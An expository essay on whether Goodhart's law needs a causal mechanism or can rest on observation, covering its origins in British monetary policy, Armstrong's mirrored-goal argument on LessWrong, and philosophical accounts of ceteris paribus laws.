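# Whether Goodhart's law can stand as an observed regularity or needs a mechanism behind it

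## What Goodhart's law says and what is in dispute

Goodhart's law is the claim that a measure stops tracking what it measured once people use it as a target. It is named after Charles Goodhart, an English economist who advised the Bank of England on monetary policy from 1968 to 1985, and it began as a remark about money statistics. People now apply it to school examinations, hospital waiting lists, academic publishing and the training of machine-learning systems. It is less clear what justifies believing it. A long list of failed measures might be enough, or the list might be weak evidence about the next measure until somebody can explain what caused the failures.

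### The money figures

In the late 1960s the monetarists, a group of economists led by Milton Friedman, argued that the amount of money people choose to hold depends predictably on a few things, chiefly incomes, prices and interest rates. Economists call this relationship the demand for money. The Bank of England asked Goodhart to test it on British data. Goodhart (1997) recalls in *Whither Now?* that the 1970 results suggested a "quite stable" relationship for both narrow money (M1, which is cash and current accounts) and broad money (M3, which adds interest-bearing deposits).

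The Bank then acted on the finding. Direct controls had restricted lending by the main banks almost continuously since 1939, and the Bank had come to think them wasteful and easy to evade. If the demand for money was stable, so that higher interest rates reliably reduced the amount people wanted to hold, interest rates could replace the controls. The Treasury worried about a credit explosion but gave way, and the reform, called Competition and Credit Control, took effect in September 1971.

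In 1972 and 1973 bank lending and broad money grew far faster than incomes and interest rates implied, and the relationship, in Goodhart's words, "broke down within a couple of years of being estimated". Hacche, another economist at the Bank, measured the breakdown in *The demand for money in the United Kingdom* (1974). He fitted equations to the years 1963 to 1971 and used them to forecast the next ten quarters. M3 grew faster than forecast in nine of the ten, and in eight of those the error was more than twice the equation's standard error. For M1 only two errors were that large. Over the ten quarters M1 grew by about 20% and M3 by about 75%.

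Goodhart attributes much of this to the reform itself, which freed banks to compete for deposits, whereas critics blamed lax monetary policy. Banks began offering large depositors market rates and issuing certificates of deposit (tradable receipts for money lodged with a bank). At times the rates were so high that well-placed firms could profit by borrowing from a bank and depositing the money again. Hacche reached much the same diagnosis. Certificates held by the private sector outside the banks rose from about £420 million to £1,470 million in fifteen months, and Canada had seen a similar surge after freeing its banks in 1967. Adding the interest rate on certificates improved his equations but did not account for all of the error.

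The original case included a causal explanation. M3 had tracked incomes and interest rates under rules that stopped the main banks from bidding for deposits, and the reform removed those rules. *What is Goodhart's Law?* (Steele, 1999) gives an everyday example. Sales of wedding rings predict births a year or so later, and the correlation is not a coincidence. But if a government restricted ring sales to slow population growth, couples would probably marry and have children without rings.

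Goodhart, however, generalised the law itself from a different observation. Equations for the demand for money worked poorly in most developed countries between 1972 and 1974, and he noticed that they almost always failed worst for whichever definition of money the central bank had chosen as its preferred indicator. At a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in 1975, he jokingly presented this as Goodhart's Law, which stated that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon ...". The paper, which he reprinted as Goodhart (1984) in *Problems of Monetary Management*, was mostly about British policy since 1971. In *Goodhart's law* (2018), he called the sentence a "humorous, throwaway line" that rested on "just some limited empirical observation".

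It is fair to call the observation "limited", because it covered one kind of equation over about three years that also included an oil shock and a sharp rise in inflation. By Goodhart's own account, central banks tended to choose the monetary aggregate with the steadiest record so far. An aggregate chosen for having the best record among several will usually perform less well afterwards, regardless of how it is used.

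The contrast between M1 and M3 looks more telling because, as Coghlan pointed out in *A transactions demand for money* (1978), the British authorities had not tried to control M1. According to *The 1981 Budget*, a history of the Thatcher government's policy, M1 kept its relationship with incomes throughout the 1970s, while broad money lost its relationship with inflation. But M1 also excludes the time deposits that banks had begun to compete for, so control and deregulation explain the contrast about equally well. Coghlan also doubted that anyone had established a stable equation for M1 before 1971, because the data from the 1960s varied too little to test one.

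M3 was also not a published target when its equation failed; Britain announced its first money targets in 1976. A cleaner test came in 1980, when Margaret Thatcher's government made the growth of £M3 (broad money in sterling) the centrepiece of its plan against inflation. Goodhart and others at the Bank had warned that the link between £M3 and incomes was too unreliable for this. That summer the authorities removed the "corset", a limit on the growth of interest-bearing deposits. Business that the banks had routed around the limit came back onto their books, and £M3 rose by nearly 5% in a month, against a Bank forecast of a little over 2%. It kept growing fast, but incomes did not follow, and the regularity collapsed. Inflation still fell at about the rate the government had wanted, though there was also a short, sharp recession.

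### From a regularity to a measure

Goodhart may not have been the first to have this idea. The American psychologist Donald Campbell had been making a similar point about social statistics since around 1969. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes his version, which is that the more people use a quantitative indicator for social decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more likely it is to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor".

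The wording most people know comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, not from Goodhart or Campbell. In 1997 she wrote about audits of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Goodhart's Law*, a glossary entry by Parker, Parsons and Azevedo, makes clear that she had examination performance in mind. McIntyre (2000) credits her, following the accounting scholar Keith Hoskin, with putting the law "more succinctly and more generally".

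Strathern's wording is more general than Goodhart's, but taken literally it is false in some cases where Goodhart's does not apply. A statistical regularity is a relation between two quantities, while a measure is one quantity. In 1973 M3 was still a tolerable count of the money in British bank accounts, but its relation to incomes had broken down. Davies, in *goodhart as epistemologist*, illustrates the difference with a thermostat, which both measures and targets the temperature of a room without making the temperature a worse measure. The number of smallpox infections likewise remains a good guide for a campaign to eradicate smallpox, however hard the campaign works to reduce it. In both examples the measure is the thing wanted, or very close to it, so there is no relation to break. (Davies has the British authorities targeting M0, a much narrower aggregate than the M3 of Goodhart's and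 Hacche's accounts, but this does not affect his point about the wording.)

The three wordings also differ in strength. Goodhart wrote "tend to", although in *Whither Now?* he remembers the line as "will collapse". Campbell's version is a matter of degree, while Strathern's allows no exceptions. Only Campbell claims that the measured activity gets worse, which is a separate claim because a measure can become useless without harming the activity.

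### Three grades of the claim

The goal, V, is what someone wants more of. The proxy, U, is a measurable quantity used in place of the goal because the two have been correlated so far. Optimisation pressure is any process that pushes the proxy up, such as a bonus scheme, competition between firms, natural selection or a search algorithm. (Where less is better, as with infections, the scale is reversed.) In Manheim and Garrabrant's simplest model, a regulator who cannot act on the goal directly sets a threshold and permits only states of the world in which the proxy exceeds it. Raising the threshold raises the pressure.

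The British episode of 1971 to 1973 is the founding case, but it fits these definitions awkwardly. The commercial banks pushed M3 up for their own reasons, after the Bank had relied on the old relationship in changing the rules. Nobody at the Bank was trying to raise M3.

Young (2025), in *Goodhart's law or duck shoving*, describes a plainer example, a surgical department with a six-month limit on waiting times. When patients reach six months without an operation, the department sends them back to the specialist for reassessment, and their recorded wait restarts from zero. Suppose the goal is to operate on patients promptly, those in most need first, and the proxy is the share of patients whose recorded wait is under six months. The rest of the example is invented, but each step is easy to imagine.

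At first the department responds to the limit by adding evening operating sessions, and patients do better than before. But the extra places go to whoever is nearest the deadline, ahead of people in worse pain who joined the list later, so patients gain less than if the same places had gone to those in most need. This is a shortfall, meaning that pursuing the proxy yields less of the goal than pursuing the goal would.

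Once the evenings are full, the department turns to reassessments. The recorded figure keeps improving, but nobody reaches the operating theatre any sooner. This is decoupling, where further gains in the proxy bring no further gains in the goal.

Finally, the reassessments become so numerous that surgeons run clinics when they would otherwise have been operating. At this point, called reversal, further gains in the proxy lower the goal, because each improvement in the figure means that somebody goes without an operation.

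It takes almost no evidence to show that choosing by a proxy yields less of the goal than the best available choice would. If V(s) is the amount of the goal that an option s yields, and s\* is the option with the highest proxy score, then V(s\*) cannot be larger than the largest V on offer. *The reverse Goodhart problem*, a post of June 2021 on the discussion forum LessWrong, calls this a tautology, which it is, except that the two could tie. But the comparison is with an ideal chooser, who can find the best option for the goal and take it. Real departments cannot do that, which is why they use proxies. A surgical department left to its own judgement might serve its patients worse than one with a crude target.

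Decoupling and reversal are empirical claims, because the definition of a proxy allows the goal to keep rising with it indefinitely, or even to rise faster the harder one pushes. Expecting decoupling requires a reason to think that the link between proxy and goal fails beyond the range in which people observed it. Expecting reversal requires a reason to think that more of the proxy will at some point reduce progress towards the goal, as happened when the clinics used up the surgeons' hours. Manheim and Garrabrant cover both possibilities when they describe further optimisation as "ineffective or harmful". The two are worth distinguishing because evidence that a measure has become useless is not evidence that pursuing it does harm.

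### Observation, accident and mechanism

An empirical generalisation is a claim that a pattern holds generally, based on observed cases rather than an account of their cause. Ships' surgeons knew that citrus juice prevented scurvy long before anyone knew of vitamin C, and they were right to hand it out. An accidental generalisation also fits every observed case, but it gives no reason to expect the pattern in new ones. For example, every coin in a purse may happen to be copper, but the next one added may be silver.

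A mechanism is the parts and causal steps that produce a pattern and determine the conditions under which it appears. In the case of scurvy, the body needs vitamin C to maintain its tissues but cannot make it, so it has to get the vitamin from food. Knowing the mechanism is useful because it helps identify when citrus will prevent the disease. In the 1860s the Royal Navy changed from lemons to West Indian limes, whose juice contains much less vitamin C, and scurvy later returned on an Arctic expedition. "Citrus prevents scurvy" had been a sound generalisation about the juice sailors had been drinking, but people could not use it to predict which changes of juice would matter.

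Two short comments under the LessWrong post address whether Goodhart's law can stand as an observed regularity or needs a mechanism behind it. The post had argued that, since reverse cases are possible, people who expect proxies to go wrong must "know something special" about the goal and the proxy. One reader answered that the law is an empirical observation. On this account, Goodhart saw proxies diverge from goals in a bad way in many domains and in a good way in none, and named a law after the pattern. The reader added that "no-one has come up with a counterexample" since, apart from two built-in exceptions. Either the proxy is close enough to the goal that maximising it does no harm, or people gain too little from moving the proxy to bother, as with age limits for discounts.

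The reply was that without a mechanism behind Goodhart's law, the chance of every example pointing in the same direction would be negligible.

The first comment is wrong about the history. Goodhart looked only at the demand for money, and other people applied the law to other domains. The comment's exceptions also partly serve as a mechanism, since they name conditions under which the failure should not appear, and the second exception is about incentives. Still, the position is reasonable, just as ships' surgeons were justified in giving sailors lemons for scurvy before anyone knew why they worked.

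The reply is that if a goal under pressure were as likely to run ahead of its proxy as to fall behind it, and the cases were independent, the goal would fall behind in twenty cases out of twenty only about once in a million times. If that reasoning holds, it shows that something produces the pattern, but not what the cause is or whether it is the same in a money market and a hospital. It therefore does not help predict which new proxies will fail.

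Both commenters take the uniformity for granted, but a third possibility is that it comes from how people choose examples. People write about a proxy that fails as a case of Goodhart's law, but have no reason to write about one that keeps working. Some of the stock examples are hypothetical. The entry for the law on the EA Forum, another discussion site, illustrates it with researchers who "might" cut one paper into three to win promotion. If people collect only the failures, the million-to-one odds no longer apply, because their list would contain nothing but failures whether proxies broke down nearly always or one time in ten.

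## Why the direction of the divergence needs explaining

The million-to-one calculation assumes that a goal could rise above its proxy as easily as fall below it. The researcher Stuart Armstrong argued for this assumption in *The reverse Goodhart problem*. One reader objected that Goodhart's law concerns any departure from the goal, in either direction. Armstrong answered that in practice people use the law to predict harm. A goal that ended up higher than expected would be a "suboptimal improvement" and hardly worth a warning. So anyone who issues the warning needs a reason to expect the goal to go down.

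### The mirrored goal

Reversal, where the goal eventually falls, needs an explanation even though shortfall does not. Armstrong shows this by taking any proxy and goal that follow this pattern and using them to construct a different goal that keeps rising under the same proxy.

Suppose that a proxy U and a goal V agree closely in the familiar range, and that V falls below U outside it. Define a new goal, V' = 2U − V. Rearranging gives V' − U = U − V, so V' is always as far above U as V is below it. If V stays within 5% of U over the familiar range, so does V'. Experience in that range therefore supports using U as a proxy for V' just as strongly as for V.

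For example, let x be the amount of something an organisation can increase, and let U = x, V = x − x²/20 and V' = x + x²/20.

| x | Proxy U | Goal V | Mirrored goal V' |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.95 | 1.05 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| 10 | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| 15 | 15 | 3.75 | 26.25 |
| 20 | 20 | 0 | 40 |

Someone who has only observed x up to about 1 sees three nearly equal quantities, and ordinary measurement error could easily hide the differences. As x grows, V slows down, peaks at 5 when x is 10, and is back to zero when x is 20, where V' is 40. An extra unit of the proxy adds about 1 − x/10 to V and 1 + x/10 to V'. Once V starts to fall, V' therefore rises more than twice as fast as U, as it does in every reversing pair, whatever the formula.

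Applying the construction twice gives back the original goal, because 2U − V' = V. So for every goal that falls below a given proxy, there is another that exceeds the proxy by the same amount. We cannot tell the two goals apart from past agreement with the proxy.

Armstrong worked out what this means for a decision-maker in an earlier post, *All I know is Goodhart*. The post defines the goal V as the proxy U plus an error W, so V = U + W, and assumes that each possible error W is exactly as likely as −W. The errors then cancel on average, so someone who knows nothing else should maximise the proxy. Someone who expects this to do harm must believe that the errors tend in one direction.

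The error also has to worsen by more than the proxy gains for the goal to end up lower than under some default course of action. Between x = 1 and x = 20, the proxy gains 19 while the error in V goes from −0.05 to −20, a fall of 19.95, so V ends up slightly below where it started. If errors were symmetrical, every change in error large enough to lower the goal would be matched by an equally likely change in the opposite direction that raised it, and many changes would be too small to lower the goal in either direction. The chance that maximising the proxy did worse than the default therefore could not exceed one half, and would usually be smaller.

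### Less artificial reverse cases

Nobody sets out to pursue 2U − V, so Armstrong also offers reverse cases that look more like real goals. A total utilitarian, who wants the largest possible sum of wellbeing, might use the welfare of the worst-off person as a proxy. More generally, the proxy might be a concave function of the goal, such as a logarithm, which rises with the goal but flattens out. It has to be scaled to match the goal in the familiar range, so that the flattening shows only beyond that range.

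One of Armstrong's concave functions, shifted to start at zero, is U = 1 − e^(−V), where U is the proxy and V is the goal. When V is 0.1, U is about 0.095, so the two are nearly equal. But raising U from 0.95 to 0.99 takes V from about 3.0 to 4.6. Equal gains in V raise U by less and less, so anyone who pushes the proxy up increases the goal by more than the proxy.

The worst-off example is less reliable than the formula. If two people have wellbeing of 10 and 1, and a redistribution leaves each with 4, the proxy rises from 1 to 4 while the total falls from 11 to 8. One commenter similarly expected average welfare to drop as a policy went from giving the worst off most of the weight to giving them all of it. A month later, in *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart*, Armstrong himself criticised the related rule of maximising the smallest of several possible utility functions. Someone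 following that rule may give up any amount of value elsewhere for a tiny chance of raising the lowest score.

Still, the total for two people is always at least twice the lower figure, so once the worse-off person passes 5.5, the total must be above the original 11. Whether the utilitarian reaches that point depends on how much there is to share out.

A commenter on *The reverse Goodhart problem* suggested a better example, a game with a beginner's strategy and an expert one. Let the goal be V = X² + Y, where X, the proxy, is skill at the expert strategy and Y is skill at the beginner's. The commenter noted that the result depends on which actions are available, so suppose a player has ten hours to practise and each hour adds one point to either skill. Spending every hour on the beginner's strategy gives V = 10. Moving one hour to the expert strategy leaves V at 10, moving five raises it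 to 30, and moving all ten raises it to 100, with the last hour alone adding 18.

People who switch from two-finger typing to touch-typing go through something like this. Expert skill is a poor guide to results at first and a good one later, whereas in the usual account of Goodhart's law a proxy is a good guide at first and fails at the extreme.

### Is the mirrored goal a cheat?

Several commenters thought the construction was contrived. One called it "cheating for all practical purposes", because V' is defined using U and people only use proxies when they cannot measure the goal well. Armstrong replied that the two goals are symmetric. V equals 2U − V', so V can also be defined using U, and somebody who had started from V' would think V was the contrived one. That seems right, since the order in which someone writes down two quantities doesn't affect how either behaves.

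The commenter then made a different claim, about how people find proxies. If someone picks a proxy at random from everything that has correlated with a goal so far, the commenter argued, its correlation with the goal will almost certainly disappear outside the observed range. Armstrong did not pick U at random as a proxy for V', because he already had U before he defined V'.

Armstrong's counterexample was a goal equal to the largest of several variables. For example, a film studio might care only about the takings of its most successful film. If the takings of any single film, or the average across all of them, rise above the current top figure, the top figure rises too, so these simple proxies keep working however hard the studio tries to increase them. Armstrong also asked whether the mathematical version of the law had a reference. The commenter had only an intuition that something like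 it must be true, and ended up less sure of it.

Even if the claim about random proxies were true, it would support only decoupling, where the goal stops correlating with the proxy, and not reversal, where the goal falls as the proxy rises. Predicting reversal requires a further reason, such as an expectation that the goal will fall back towards its average.

Another commenter objected that V' is more complicated than V. If U is GDP and V is human flourishing, V' is "twice GDP minus human flourishing". Armstrong conceded a little, calling the two "almost equally hard to define". Both definitions require saying what flourishing is, which is the hard part. V' also requires defining GDP, which is easy by comparison. The commenter also doubted that V and V' would correlate equally well with U. The correlation coefficients can indeed differ, but the gap between goal and proxy is the same size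 in both cases.

Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* mentions in passing a similar puzzle about induction. The philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the predicate "grue", which applies to things examined before a certain date if they are green, and to everything else if it is blue. Until that date, every green emerald anyone examines is also grue. The date in the definition is not enough reason to reject "grue", because someone who grew up with "grue" and its counterpart, "bleen", would need a date to define "green". People are right to expect the next emerald to be green, but their reasons have to include more than the emeralds already examined.

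Armstrong agrees that mirrored goals are strange. *All I know is Goodhart* gives the example of a factory whose goal is to make nails and whose proxy is the number of straight pieces of metal. As the factory gains control of more of the world's metal, the number of pieces rises while the number of nails falls. The mirrored goal is twice the number of pieces minus the number of nails, which he calls "an odd utility indeed". People can dismiss it because they know what nails are for, but that knowledge is about human wants and can't be deduced from the fact that one quantity is a proxy for another.

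The objection about scale is stronger. Someone who maximises V, the logarithm of V or e to the power V will choose the same actions, provided the outcomes are certain. A commenter therefore found it "fishy" to attach so much importance to a goal rising faster than its proxy. In the numerical example, V' and U rank every value of x in the same order, so U could equally be described as a perfect proxy for V'.

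The scale also matters when there are gambles. A guaranteed x of 10 is better by the proxy than an even chance of 0 or 19, which averages 9.5. But the gamble is better by V', with an average of about 18.5 against 15 for the guaranteed option.

However, no change of scale can turn a fall into a rise. In the example, x = 20 is worse for V than x = 10 whatever units one uses. Neth proves a general version of this, showing that Actual Balance, Neth's condition for proxy-maximising to leave things worse than they were at the start, still holds under any rescaling that preserves the ranking of outcomes. Armstrong's description of reverse cases therefore has to lose the word "faster", but his argument only needs the difference between a goal that keeps rising and one that turns down, and that difference remains.

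The last objection is about target shooting. Let x be the distance in inches to the right of the bullseye, let the goal be V = −|x|, and suppose that faulty sights point one inch to the right. The proxy, U = 1 − |x − 1|, measures closeness to the point where the sights aim. For shots to the left of the bullseye, U and V are equal. Between the bullseye and the aiming point, V falls by as much as U rises. The mirrored goal, V', peaks at x = 1, where the faulty sights point. As the commenter put it, a shooter doesn't get "the luxury of drawing your bullseye after you shoot". Someone who had wanted V' from the start would have missed it in some other way.

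This comment, which Armstrong left unanswered, is the best of the four because it gives a reason for the asymmetry. People choose a goal first and then look for a proxy, so the proxy's errors are failures to match the goal. But this is a fact about how people choose proxies, which is the kind of fact Armstrong was asking for.

It also produces reversal only where the goal has a point beyond which going further makes things worse. A javelin thrower who wants distance straight down the field but always throws ten degrees off line loses about 1.5% of each throw's distance. A longer throw still lands further down the field, so getting stronger never causes a reversal.

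### Where the asymmetry could come from

Armstrong shows that reversal does not follow from the definitions of a goal and a proxy, even when the goal and proxy have a long record of agreement. It must also depend on some further fact about the goals people have, the proxies available to them or how they choose between proxies.

Armstrong himself suggests that the explanation is the fragility of value, the idea that people want several things together and losing any one of them spoils the rest. He adds that the effect would be much weaker if the proxy were a smoothed version of the minimum of those things, since neglecting any one of them would lower the proxy too.

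Whether optimizing a proxy makes things worse can also depend on the starting point. Neth describes a world with limited resources in which the goal is happiness plus beauty and the proxy is happiness alone. Pushing happiness to its limit uses up everything that could have gone into beauty and leaves a total of about 4.25, short of the best possible total of about 6.6. If the world began with 3 of each, the total has fallen from 6, but if it began with 2 of each, the total has risen slightly from 4.

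The distribution of the proxy's errors may matter too. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* models a proxy as the goal plus an independent error. In this model, one should limit how hard one selects for high scores if the error has a heavy tail, meaning that extreme values are much more common than in a normal distribution. If the tail is light, one can select as hard as one likes.

None of this establishes how often real proxies turn harmful. One commenter accused Armstrong of begging the question by "assuming a contradictory function into existence" without actual examples. An invented function is enough to refute the claim that proxies must eventually do harm, but it is no evidence against the weaker claim that real proxies usually do, which has to be checked against actual cases.

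## The view that observation is enough

Someone who treats Goodhart's law as an empirical generalisation can accept everything Armstrong showed about mirrored goals. The definitions of goal and proxy don't force the goal to fall behind, just as the definition of a raven doesn't make ravens black. People believe ravens are black because they keep seeing black ones, and they can believe Goodhart's law because people in very different lines of work, often unaware of one another's results, have kept seeing measures fail when they are optimised.

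### Separate discoveries

According to Manheim's *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (2020), Campbell and Goodhart noted the problem independently. Campbell presented a version of his paper at a social psychology conference in Hungary in May 1974, the year before Goodhart spoke in Sydney. He also worked on a different subject from Goodhart, how to evaluate social programmes.

Campbell (1976), in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change*, drew on other people's fieldwork. Some American police forces were under pressure to raise their clearance rates, the share of crimes they solved, and officers could do this by not recording complaints until they had solved them. A burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to other unsolved burglaries, probably including some he had not committed. Staff at an employment office that rated them by the number of people they placed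 in jobs concentrated on the easiest cases. A separate literature on Soviet industry described how factories made only their heaviest products, such as the largest nails, when their targets were set by weight, and only their smallest when targets were set by number of items.

These reports come from two opposed economic systems and several kinds of organisation, so a local habit is unlikely to explain why they agree. Campbell took the evidence seriously but called it "predominantly anecdotal".

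Three more writers are often cited. The sociologist Robert Merton wrote in 1936 about the unanticipated consequences of deliberate action. In 1975 the management scholar Steven Kerr described organisations that reward one thing while hoping for another. The economist Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that a relationship estimated under one policy may not hold under another. The five writers were not all describing the same pattern, so their work does not amount to five separate discoveries of it.

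Merton's subject was much wider, and many of the actions it covers involve no measure at all. Kerr's cases do not depend on a correlation breaking down. A university that rewards research and hopes for good teaching will get research, whether or not the two went together before. Boettger and Greer (1994), in *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B*, doubt that Kerr's examples are all mistakes. They argue that organisations often have to serve two contradictory goals, and may deliberately reward one while hoping for the other. If so, what looks like a badly chosen proxy may be a compromise.

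Lucas gives the observational view the least support, because he argued from a theory of how people respond to policy. In *Goodhart's law*, Goodhart writes that his own remark had no such "deeper underlying analysis" behind it. He thinks his remark contains the core of Lucas's argument but is more general, because officials who have set a target may also change their own behaviour, or ignore manipulation by the people they regulate, so that they can claim success.

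Manheim and Garrabrant note that Campbell's and Lucas's claims, like Goodhart's, were specific at first. Later readers may therefore have created some of the agreement between them by broadening each claim until it overlapped with the others, though Campbell's and Goodhart's claims remain the closest match.

A comparison between targeted and untargeted measures would be better evidence than agreement between authors. *On Some Recent Developments in Monetary Economics*, a Reserve Bank of Australia paper, describes Andersen's 1985 comparison of monetary aggregates across a range of developed economies. In each country, the aggregate that policymakers targeted had a different relationship with the wider economy from the aggregates they did not target. This is more informative than a list of failures because the untargeted aggregates show what happened without a target. However, a different relationship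 is not necessarily a weaker one, and central banks had not chosen their targets at random.

*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) says that in machine learning, too, growing empirical evidence strengthened belief in the law before anyone had formalised it.

### Regularities that came before their explanations

Scientists have often been right to rely on a regularity they could not yet explain. In 1609 Johannes Kepler announced that Mars moves around the sun in an ellipse, which he had worked out from Tycho Brahe's observations. His guess at the cause, a kind of magnetism in the sun, was wrong, and Isaac Newton did not publish the correct explanation until 1687. Astronomers who waited for a mechanism before using ellipses would have gone 78 years without the best predictions available.

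Peter Rossi, an American sociologist, also started from observation, on a subject closer to Goodhart's law. He summarised the main trends in evaluations of social programmes as a set of "laws", and only then offered explanations for them (Rossi, 1987). His more pessimistic findings were that successful programmes are difficult to design and that few people manage it. A government could sensibly use those findings to plan for disappointment without knowing why programmes fail.

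People can act on Goodhart's law in the same way. The research glossary's entry on *Goodhart's law* uses it to predict that people will abuse the metrics for evaluating science, and a university that believes this can keep reading its researchers' papers instead of only counting them. Campbell describes a case in Texarkana where contractors gave extra lessons to children who had fallen behind and were paid according to how much each child's test score rose. An outside evaluator discovered that the contractors were teaching the answers to questions on the final test. A school board can hire such an evaluator without having a theory of cheating.

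But Kepler could check the ellipse against positions of Mars all around its orbit, and Rossi could draw on evaluations of programmes that worked as well as those that failed, whereas most of the familiar examples of Goodhart's law are on record because something went wrong. The ellipse was also precise enough for a bad prediction to be obvious. It is harder to tell what would count as a bad prediction from Goodhart's law, because its defenders allow exceptions.

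### False or empty

A ceteris paribus law holds only when other things are equal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ceteris Paribus Laws* (2011) separates two kinds. A comparative law relates a change in one quantity to a change in another, as long as everything the first does not influence stays the same. For example, the more alcohol drivers have in their blood, the more likely they are to crash. An exclusive law, such as "birds can fly", holds if nothing interferes. It is usually impossible to list every interference, since there is no end to the things that could stop a bird from flying.

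Exclusive laws face a standard dilemma, which the philosopher Marc Lange attributes to Carl Hempel. If the law is stated without exceptions, or with a finite list of them, it is probably false, because an unlisted exception will turn up. If we add "unless something interferes", the law may become trivial, like the claim that birds can fly except when they can't.

Goodhart's law has the same problem. The claim "every measure that people target stops being a good one" is false if a single thermostat works. Adding "unless something prevents it" makes the claim compatible with any record of success.

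Paul Pietroski and Georges Rey tried to fill in the open clause by saying that anyone who asserts the law promises to explain each exception by some factor for which there is separate evidence. If a bird cannot fly, for example, an X-ray might show a broken wing. John Earman and John Roberts objected that this test is too easy to pass. "All spherical bodies conduct electricity" passes it, because each ball that doesn't conduct has a molecular structure that explains why. The opposite of Goodhart's law, that targeted measures keep working, would also pass, since an investigator could find some cause for each failure, such as banks bidding for deposits.

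John Stuart Mill thought that laws describe tendencies, so that there are no real exceptions. All heavy bodies tend to fall, even a balloon, which the air holds up. Goodhart's phrase "tend to collapse" fits this reading. Peter Lipton objects that one still has to specify the conditions in which the tendency appears, which brings back the original problem. Physicists can at least add up the forces on a balloon, but nobody has a comparable rule for combining the pressure on a hospital's waiting-time figures with whatever keeps them accurate.

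Lange answers that scientists in a discipline share an understanding of which disturbances matter. Economists who hold that a larger supply lowers the price can ignore the chance that a comet will wipe out the market, because comets rarely do. He contrasts this with a runner who claims she can run a four-minute mile but adds another exception after each failure, such as "except on this track", and so commits herself to nothing. Lange's answer might rescue Goodhart's law within monetary economics, but it does less for the general version, because central bankers, head teachers and software engineers have no common training in which failures to disregard.

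Gerhard Schurz reads such laws as claims about what normally happens. "Birds can normally fly" implies that most birds can, which anyone can check by counting. This reading suits the observational view best, because it requires neither a complete list of exceptions nor an account of causes. But it makes the law depend on a count that the usual examples do not provide. Schurz expects most birds to fly because natural selection removes creatures whose parts do not work. That reasoning doesn't apply to the failure of measures. If anything, one would expect organisations to drop measures that keep misleading them.

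A comparative version of the law avoids most of these difficulties. Campbell's wording is comparative, since it relates more use of an indicator to more corruption. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a randomised experiment can test a comparative law even if nobody knows which other factors matter. Suppose an education ministry picks half its schools by lot and pays them for their scores on one test. Later it gives every pupil a second test of the same skills, with no payment attached. If the first test predicts the second less well in the paid schools than in the others, the payment has weakened the link, whatever the reason. The result would strictly apply only to schools like the ones in the experiment, but it would be evidence for the law even if nobody knew the mechanism.

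James Woodward and Christopher Hitchcock offer an account that fits such experiments. On their account, a generalisation need only stay true when somebody intervenes to change one of its variables within some range. The ministry could therefore establish a useful law about payments of a certain size even if much larger or smaller payments had other effects.

### The exceptions claimed for the law

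The commenter who defended the law as an observation in *The reverse Goodhart problem* allowed an exception for proxies that are close enough to the goal. The commenter's example was *Moneyball*, Michael Lewis's 2003 book about how the Oakland Athletics baseball team found undervalued players using statistics such as on-base percentage, which is how often a batter reaches base.

It is hard to tell whether a proxy is close before knowing the outcome. A good past correlation isn't enough, as broad money and Armstrong's mirrored goals both show. If people call a proxy close only after it has survived, the exception for close proxies is no better than the runner's excuses.

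In baseball, a better reason, available in advance, is that a batter can hardly reach base more often without helping his team. Except on home runs, a team has to get players on base to score, and it has a limited number of outs. But this is an argument about how teams score runs, so the defender of pure observation has relied on causal knowledge to decide where the law applies.

Researchers could instead rely on observation by sorting measures into kinds, without knowing what became of them, and then counting how often each kind fails. If measures like on-base percentage usually last and measures like broad money usually don't, "close enough" could be defined without hindsight. Nobody in the thread offered such a count.

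The same commenter's exception for cases where people gain little from moving the proxy is easier to apply beforehand. For example, we can work out what a senior discount is worth before anyone decides whether to lie about their age. Campbell's comparison of voting and census figures in Chicago gives this exception some support. Elections there had elaborate safeguards against fraud and the census had few, but people distrusted the voting figures and widely trusted the census. Campbell thought they were right, because jobs, money and power depended on votes, while politicians had until recently made little use of the census.

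Age is a poor example, though, because the gain is small and customers could not change their age even for a larger discount. The cost-of-living index in Campbell's paper is also an awkward case for this exception. American policymakers regularly used it in their decisions, yet Campbell listed it with the census as apparently resistant to distortion. A defender could reply that the people who would gain from a different figure cannot influence it. That may well be true, but it is a further exception, which the commenter had not mentioned.

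Another commenter in the thread insisted that the goal always suffers under strong pressure, "barring a discontinuity". They meant that trying to maximise the proxy might lead people to a new method that produces far more of the goal than the old one. This exception is the hardest to apply in advance, because nobody can know which targets will prompt an invention. Afterwards, a defender could explain away almost any success as the result of a new method.

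The claim that no one has found a counterexample therefore gives the law little support until somebody specifies what would count as one. For the surgical department with the six-month limit, outside doctors could assess the pain and disability of everyone on the list before the limit took effect. The department would also record how much its managers stood to gain from a better figure, and why the figure did or did not count as close to the goal. If the gain was large, the figure was not close and managers worked hard to improve it, the law would predict that patients' health would no longer improve as the waiting-time figure did. If health kept improving by just as much for each gain in the figure, that would be a counterexample. One such result would refute a law that allowed no other exceptions, but it would take a long run of them to refute a law about what normally happens.

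### Measures that survive being targets

In *goodhart as epistemologist*, Davies makes the law easier to defend by narrowing it to policies that rely on proxies for the hidden internal states of complex systems. Sumner defines it similarly in *Goodhart’s Law and NGDP targeting*, answering a reader who asked whether nominal GDP, the value of a country's output at current prices, would lose its significance if the US Federal Reserve targeted it. He says the law concerns an intermediate target, whose relationship with the policy goal breaks down once the central bank adopts it. On this definition, the law does not apply to a central bank that can target its goal directly.

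Davies's thermostat and smallpox count are direct targets of this kind. His other example is inflation, which central banks now mostly target directly rather than through the money supply. He accepts that this causes problems, but not the sort Goodhart ran into.

These cases refute Strathern's popular wording only if it allows no exceptions. If it means that measures normally fail, three exceptions don't refute it, just as penguins, ostriches and kiwis don't refute the claim that birds can normally fly.

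Cases of successful control, such as the thermostat, do not refute Goodhart's wording, which is about regularities. The thermostat can even serve as an example of the collapse he described. In a house with no thermostat and a fire that burns at a constant rate, the rooms are colder on cold days. Once a thermostat controls the heating, the rooms stay at about 20°C in most weather, and the correlation between outdoor and indoor temperature largely disappears because the control works.

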